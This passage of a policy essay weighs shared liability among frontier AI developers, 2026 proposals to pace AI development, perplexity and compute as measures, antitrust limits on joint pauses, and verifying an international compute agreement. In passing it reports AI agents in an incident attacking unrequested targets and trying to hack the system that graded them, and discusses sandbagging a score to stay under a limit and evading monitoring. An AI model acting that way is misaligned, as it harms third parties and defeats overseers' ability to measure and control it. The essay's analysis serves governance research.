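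Friedman is nevertheless open to a lower threshold, because a bankrupt company might have been close to an important safety discovery, or less scrupulous competitors might buy its technology. He would then limit the moral hazard in other ways, perhaps by making rivals' payments loans that the responsible company has to repay and by ending its access to government grants. He also argues that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a company cannot pay. Moving that cost to rivals would give them a reason to object to recklessness.

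In *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, Füllbrunn and Neugebauer describe an experiment in which players' losses fell partly on their group. Players took more risk than when they bore their own losses, but much less than theory predicted, as if they felt responsible for the others. This restraint gradually faded as they repeated the game, which is not encouraging for companies in a long race.

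The insurance industry is a more direct test. In 1997, Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith compared American insurers' investments before and after states set up guaranty associations. Shareholder-owned insurers made riskier investments afterwards, so their rivals do not seem to have restrained them. Friedman can reply that rivals had little reason to try under these associations, which charged insurers by size rather than riskiness and usually capped each insurer's yearly payment at 1% or 2% of its premiums.

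However, his own formula may not be different enough. Computing power, parameters and revenue all mainly measure a company's size. If A and another company were the same size but A had far better security, they would still owe the same $90 billion, and A could reduce its share only by shrinking. A formula that included audit results would reward care better, although companies would then have more to dispute.

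Even with a good formula, careful companies would pay for a careless one. Miller would presumably object, since he thinks responsibility for a missing share stays with whoever failed to provide it. On Karnein's view, the careful companies would have a grievance against F but not against the victims. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) avoids this unfairness. It would make developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had taken every precaution. If several developers had contributed to a harmful model, the victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. A rival with no part in the model would pay nothing, which is fairer but would give it no financial reason to care how the model's developers behaved.

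### Losses beyond the whole industry's means

Joint liability raises the limit on what victims can recover but does not remove it. If six companies could each pay $200 billion, together they could cover $1.2 trillion, or 7.5% of the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. They might have much less after a catastrophe, because most of an AI company's wealth is its market value, which depends on investors expecting it to keep selling AI. If governments responded to F's accident by restricting similar models, the other five could lose much of their value just as the $300 billion fell due.

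Liability does not work for the worst outcomes. Nobody could sue over human extinction, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that regulators need to require precautions in advance, because the threat of damages cannot make a company guard against harms that exceed what it could pay. Similarly, in Chen and Hua's theoretical model of AI products, regulation can limit extreme risks better than liability can.

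*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover these losses and charge each developer a fee in advance, based on its estimated risk. The estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Charging in advance means a company would pay for the risk it created even if the resulting disaster would have destroyed the company or the courts. The fees would be only as accurate as the surveys, whose respondents would be guessing about events that have never happened.

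### Decades without a claim

If the six developers together have a 3% chance of causing a serious accident each year, the average wait for one is 33 years. An executive who stays for five years has an 86% chance of leaving before one happens. If one developer doubles its yearly risk from 0.5% to 1%, the average wait falls only from 33 years to about 29, a change nobody could detect from the accident record.

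Since 1975, federal law has made American nuclear operators share liability for large accidents. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, currently up to about $160 million per reactor. No accident has ever triggered these payments. The scheme may deserve some of the credit for that, but it also means there is no direct evidence of how well the scheme would work.

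A jointly owned insurer, as Friedman suggests, could turn the risk of a catastrophe into a regular expense. If the $500 billion accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, the five rivals' expected payments would be $3 billion a year, which the insurer could collect in premiums. Managers would notice if their premium rose after a bad audit. But insurers base premiums on past claims, and the deposit insurer that Friedman takes as a model has data from hundreds of bank failures. An AI insurer would have to rely mostly on smaller incidents and audits, so it would need its members to disclose them.

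### What rivals could see, and what they might hide

AI developers currently see very little of their rivals' conduct and sometimes don't see enough of their own. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the breach of Hugging Face. Competitors could not have warned OpenAI about an intrusion that it had not noticed itself.

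Friedman answers that shared liability would change what companies are willing to reveal. A company that faced a $90 billion bill for F's mistakes would insist on audits of F and would have to accept audits in return. This is plausible if outside auditors report only their conclusions, but less plausible if competitors inspect each other directly, because that would again expose trade secrets.

The scheme would also give the companies a shared reason to keep F from losing in court. At present, F's rivals might like to see it lose a large lawsuit. Under shared liability, a verdict against F would cost them $300 billion, so they would have reason to help pay for its lawyers, lobby for narrower liability and keep quiet about evidence that could help the victims. This seems more serious than the collusion in the laboratory, where the players at least reduced pollution. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law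 at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* already raises the concern that liability after the event can discourage developers from producing evidence about their own risks.

Friedman concedes that the scheme would lose its effect if courts rarely found companies liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect victims to have trouble proving that a particular developer's conduct caused their losses, or even noticing that AI was involved. Shared liability would therefore need strict reporting duties, strong whistleblower protection and probably a rule like the Future of Life Institute's, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness. An antitrust exemption should cover agreements about safety but not agreements about how to fight lawsuits.

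### Companies outside the scheme

An American law could not easily make a Chinese developer pay for F's accident, or for an accident of its own. If the scheme covered damage caused by developers outside the law's reach, its members would be paying for companies they could not influence. If it did not, the scheme would not compensate the victims of those developers, and members would be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not share the liability.

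Insurance law offers a partial solution, because an insurer generally has to join a state's guaranty association to do business there. Congress could likewise require any company, American or foreign, to join a similar association before selling frontier AI in the United States, and require foreign members to keep enough money in the country to pay their share. This would cover companies that want American customers, but not a developer that lets anyone download its model for free, which may have no customers or assets in the United States.

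Domestic companies might also try to escape liability. A large technology company could put its AI work into a subsidiary with few assets, which would run out of money early in a disaster and leave rivals with most of the bill. The law could prevent this by making parent companies liable too, so that the scheme doesn't reward the kind of company it was meant to make more careful.

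## Proposals to limit the pace of AI development together

Shared liability would still let each company develop AI as fast as it could afford to. During 2026, leading developers and their staff proposed more direct limits, either on how fast AI may improve or on how capable it may become. These proposals are closer than most to a collective obligation, because a limit does little if only one developer keeps it. They need a measure of progress that works at every company, and American antitrust law may forbid some of them.

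### Four proposals, June to November 2026

Anthropic made the first of these proposals in June, in *When AI builds itself*. It described how much of the company's research its own models now do and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the central passage. Anthropic wrote that if developers could check on each other, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

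Strictly, this is a forecast and not a promise, and it depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. Anthropic said it would help build them, a statement that Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* treats with sarcasm. A pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations likens this to an extremely complex form of arms control.

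Offers of this kind can also leave everyone waiting. If six developers each say they will pause if the other five do, they keep their word whether they all pause or all carry on, so somebody still has to arrange a common date for the pause.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. The statement is not binding, but it is fairly good evidence that senior people at rival companies believe in some joint course of action, which is one of Schwenkenbecher's conditions for a joint obligation. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms before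 the government gets involved.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, much as regulators do with aircraft. By September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also called for slowing development, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

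His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
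3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

The evaluators in the first step would make it possible to verify compliance with the limits in the second. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include both, with speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

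OpenAI's proposal came in two parts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) released the company's measurements of its own progress and proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They also want proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone crosses each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would follow a breach.

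| Proposal | Who would be bound | What would trigger the duty | Who would verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Anthropic, loosely | Other developers near the frontier verifiably slow down or stop | Not settled; the systems do not exist yet |
| Employees, July | Nobody | Nothing, since it is a request to the US government | Nobody yet; the tools it asks for might make this possible |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic for the first step; frontier companies in democratic countries for the second | The first step applies now; the second needs an agreement | Evaluators embedded in each company |
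| Altman and Brockman, November | Frontier developers that agree | A model is about to cross the next capability limit | Not stated |

### A ceiling or a speed limit

OpenAI proposes a ceiling on capability, while Amodei mostly proposes a limit on how fast it grows. These rules would burden developers differently. Suppose the leading developer scores 50 on some measure of capability and its nearest rival scores 40. With a ceiling of 60, the leader would have to stop once it got there, and the rival could catch up completely. With a limit of five points a year, the leader could stay ten points ahead for as long as the rule lasted.

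A capability ceiling and a speed limit both treat every company equally in one sense, as equal ceilings and equal cuts did in the six-developer case. But a ceiling disadvantages the leader most, while a speed limit mainly disadvantages companies that hoped to overtake it. A ceiling also requires someone to decide which level of capability is dangerous. A speed limit doesn't require that decision, but it would let every developer reach the dangerous level eventually.

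### What perplexity measures

Pachocki's proposed yardstick is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N for a text of N tokens, then

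average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a model assigned the correct token a probability of 80%, 50% and 30% in three places. Its losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.20, which average 0.71. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.01, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures, and a loss of 0.60 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.82.

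Pachocki argues that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly make use of it. He also thinks the measure would work no matter how much of the research AI was doing. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's main loss figures, which convert to perplexity as follows.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity |
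|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Pachocki admits he does not know what those further abilities will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A first limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where serious danger begins, though it may be better than having no limit.

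Developers may not have long to agree on a shared limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test text is small, as the company acknowledges.

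### The same text and the same units

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' losses per token hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 84. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 140, the first model has a loss of 0.70 per token and the second 0.60. Under a rule that companies must stop when loss per token falls below 0.65, only the second company would have to stop.

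Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. They seem to be right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models in the example the same score.

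Agreeing on a test text is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own unpublished code, and some code is easier to predict. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, outsiders can compare only how steeply the two loss curves fall. A common text would also have to stay out of every company's training data, because training on a text can improve a model's predictions of it without making the model more capable.

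An independent body could solve both problems by keeping a secret text and running the test itself, but companies would have to give it access to their models before later training. OpenAI has not proposed such a body. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks, so each developer would apparently grade itself.

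### What a perplexity limit would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with the company's own loss curve and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

First, it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code, but they measure loss before that stage. Here are some of Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage gives them.

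| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

The index is Anthropic's own, but other evidence supports it. The best score on a public index by Epoch AI, a research group, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Mowshowitz finds that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed over much the same period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit agreed in 2023 would have missed most of the progress between those two models. Pachocki, however, wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

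Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change the score through its choices about training and test format. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a company close to a limit would want a worse score, which is easier to get. For example, the developer of a model with a loss of 0.68 could cut the probability of every sensible token by 5% and spread the difference over nonsense tokens. The loss would rise by −ln 0.95, to 0.73, but the model would still rank the sensible tokens in the same order, and the developer could undo the change at any time. An inspector would probably catch such a crude trick, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had chosen its training data partly to get a worse score.

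Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game, but he agrees that deliberately spoiling the score on a known text would be trivial.

The third objection is that companies under a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says may be more dangerous. He could well be right, because a model rewarded for high scores may learn to cheat to get them. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that graded them.

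Given these objections, perplexity seems more useful as an early warning than as the only limit. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Computation, task length and automated research

Other measures have different blind spots.

| Measure | What an outsider can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How strong a model is before reinforcement learning, if the company allows a test | Later training |
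| Computation used | Roughly how large a training run is | Better methods that need less computation |
| Length of tasks completed | How much a released model can do by itself | Unreleased models, and abilities that a model hides |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How close a company is to recursive self-improvement, but only from its internal records | Whether the automated work matters much |

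Computation depends on physical equipment, which inspectors can count, but a limit on it becomes looser as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer using the same amount of computation can train a model that would originally have needed nine times as much. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity for this reason.

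Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on computation. He objects that a cap on finished models would let companies keep accumulating better methods, which they could use as soon as the cap was raised and which a rival country could steal. A computation cap that covered experiments as well as large training runs would at least slow that work.

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its best models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later. Outsiders can test any released model this way without the company's help. But they have to keep writing longer tasks, and METR said a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was already near the upper end of what METR could measure. Public tests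 also can't show what a company's unreleased models are doing, which is the main worry about recursive self-improvement.

The share of research done by AI addresses that worry most directly, but it is the hardest to define. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A limit of "no more than a fivefold speed-up" would mean little until someone decided which of these measures to use.

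Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Evaluators from several organisations would be embedded at Anthropic to monitor its figures. Their access would not remove all doubt. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

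### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. In form, a joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

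Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. An engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because the Sherman Act rests on the judgement that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to AI developers, since most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not their customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

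The design of a pause matters a great deal. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and tells the others, who then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, the risk is small.
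- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still hold back another's products.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might find it illegal per se.

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Pachocki's common limits would be close to a formal agreement if the companies negotiated a ceiling and promised each other to respect it. Kaplan describes the limits as something each developer could adopt individually, which sounds much safer legally.

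On September 18, days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the essay. Felstead calls an agreement the key element of a Section 1 case, and praise for a rival's essay is much weaker evidence of one than a contract would be.

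Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right about different kinds of work. A company can publish its loss curve, give evaluators access or delay its own model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. A binding common ceiling requires companies to agree, so it carries much more antitrust risk.

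There is little support for a broad exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead takes a similar view and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at stated thresholds, because developers would not be conspiring if they stopped to obey a law. The speed limits in Amodei's proposed legislation would have the same advantage.

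### Self-interest and what companies could do now

Some critics think the companies' proposals mainly benefit the companies themselves. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* calls for broad public deliberation instead of deference to the loudest voices, and stresses how much Amodei has at stake.

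The suspicion of self-interest has some basis, because a speed limit would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the terms, but it does not show that they invented the danger. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of their conduct. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress by publishing its loss figures, and many of the employees who signed the July statement work for companies that trail the leader.

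In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on Altman and Brockman's post, Downes (2026) calls their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman could answer that a limit is still a limit if it moves only after safeguards are proven adequate. But until somebody specifies the first limit, Downes is right that the proposal sets none in practice.

Others want the companies to act without waiting for each other. Davidmanheim proposes starting with a halt to all training until developers agree on rules. Anthropic replies in the June essay that a company stopping alone would change who is in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Experience partly supports this. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) notes that developers ignored the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which Felstead attributes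 to the collective action problem.

Yet OpenAI's September pause, which it said came at "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic's later delay indicate that the companies can withstand short pauses that others do not join. Some useful steps put them at less of a disadvantage than a pause. Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and both companies have published their loss curves. Mowshowitz has called on Google and the other frontier developers to publish theirs, which they could do without an agreement.

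## Verifying an international agreement by monitoring computing

Even if every American developer kept to a limit, developers in other countries could continue. Amodei's plan leaves that problem to governments, which would have to agree on limits and find a way to check each other's compliance. Computing is a good thing to monitor because 100,000 chips are much harder to hide than a company's plans and code.

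### A draft agreement to halt the advance

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such an agreement, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely.

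The parties to the agreement would be states. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring. Other states would have a reason to join because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.

The main rules limit the computation that a developer may use for training.

| Type of training | Rule |
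|---|---|
| A run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the technical body makes an exception for something like medical technology |
| A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved techniques |
| A run below 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded this limit in mid-2025, and people could keep using them. The agreement would also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips, but would allow work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

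A state accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of chips and would still risk attack if it then worked on superintelligence.

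The Council's consensus rule is a serious weakness because the Council could not find the United States or China in breach without that country's own vote. Each country would ultimately have to deter the other by threatening to act alone.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan has serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025.

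### How a promise between states would bind companies

Under this agreement, the United States, rather than OpenAI, would have to assure China that nobody within US borders exceeds the limits. To do that, it would have to pass laws that bind OpenAI. Congress passed a similar law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each state would also need an agency with the power to punish banned research.

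Companies could still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a monitored building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

An agreement between states would cover every developer in a member country, including those that would never sign a voluntary pledge. It would also largely avoid the antitrust problem. But a government may protect its own companies. If a developer secretly trained a much better model, its government might use the model rather than report it. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to check the government as well as the company.

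States face the same collective action problem as companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, points out that countries might refuse to restrict their companies unless they can see their rivals doing the same. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the most advanced Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Why computing is easier to check than code

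Chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, whereas anyone with access to a company's code can copy it in minutes, and the copy takes up no noticeable space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier training needs huge amounts of computing and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

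The rest of the supply chain also depends on a few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. A state that wanted to make such chips in secret would have to reproduce much of this supply chain. China is already building its own supply chain, so the bottleneck may not last.

### From registration to inspection

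Verification would begin with a register. Within 120 days, each state would have to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. States would record the chips' location, type and, where possible, serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

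A complete register would show how many chips exist and who is responsible for them, but not what they are doing. It would also be hard to complete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough to fill one to ten data centres of 100,000 chips each. The register would not cover most ordinary computers either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, excludes consumer graphics chips and does not settle whether anyone could use them for a violation.

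The next step is to find the buildings. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can pick up the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 H100s (about 7 megawatts for the chips alone) to stand out from above because of their size, substations and heat. But satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Investigators would need sales records, electricity data and informants to find smaller sites.

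Operators would then declare what their chips are doing, such as answering customers' questions with an existing model. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives inspectors a specific claim that they could test in several ways.

| Way of checking | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connections | The operator links chips with cables fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one | New training methods may need less communication between chips |
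| Traffic records | A device records a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the data centre, and the operator later shows that the declared work matches it | Reveals nothing about data centres that nobody has declared |
| Power and current sensors | Inspectors compare the electricity that chips draw with what the declared work should need | A small training run can hide within the margin of error |
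| Repeating a sample | Computers that both sides trust run part of the declared work again | Both sides need to trust the computers, and identical work can give slightly different results |
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps its own record of what it does | A determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips |

Research on these methods is recent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the traffic records. The fingerprints are hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. An inspector can hold them but cannot read the data from them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, a newer chip.

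For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the field and interviewed 18 experts. They think states could eventually verify compliance with considerable confidence, but cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. The most optimistic experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought mass production of verification hardware could begin within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought the whole approach was impossible. Until better technology is ready, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site or have operators switch the chips off.

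*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can confirm that a suspicious building contains chips, count them and compare them with the register. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

But these inspections need the Council's consensus too, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty makes inspections harder to block. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would require a larger Council, since neither of two members could outvote the other.

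People inside a secret project may be better placed to reveal it than any sensor. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and allows American and Chinese officials to interview AI researchers. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively ready to use but are uncertain how effective they would be, because a small and loyal team may keep a secret.

They also point out that a cheat will choose the step least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 40% at hidden ones, a sensible cheat would build a hidden site.

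### How long a forbidden training run would take

A hidden cluster is most dangerous if it can finish a forbidden run before anyone finds it. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, then takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

With 100,000 chips, that is 29 days. Reaching the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundredth of the time. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard it is to find clusters of each size.

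| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days | Unclear |
| 16 | 495 years | 5 years | Hard |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would be almost useless for exceeding a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could exceed the draft's limit in a month. A lower limit leaves a larger margin of safety, but inspectors have to find much smaller clusters.

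Occasional visits to declared sites would not be enough. As the top row shows, a data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the draft's limit in seven hours, before inspectors with a right to enter within 24 hours arrived. Large sites would need continuous monitoring.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁶ today. Some advances come all at once, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

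Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually monitor consumers' computers. This is the main reason for the ban on research. This ban is much harder to verify than a count of chips, because a few people with ordinary equipment may be able to develop a better method.

The draft counts training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning, but sets no limit on the computation used to run a finished model. This is a gap because a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

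In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption is harder to defend now that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for automated research. An agreement signed now would have to control what existing models work on as well as what developers train. Inspectors would need to tell AI research apart from ordinary programming, which would be harder and more intrusive than spotting a training run.

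### Counting uranium and counting chip-hours

The obvious model is the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Its inspectors count and weigh material to check that what remains at a facility matches what it received minus what it sent out. More than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals help show that nobody has moved material between visits. Inspectors can also take swabs to detect the traces that uranium enrichment leaves.

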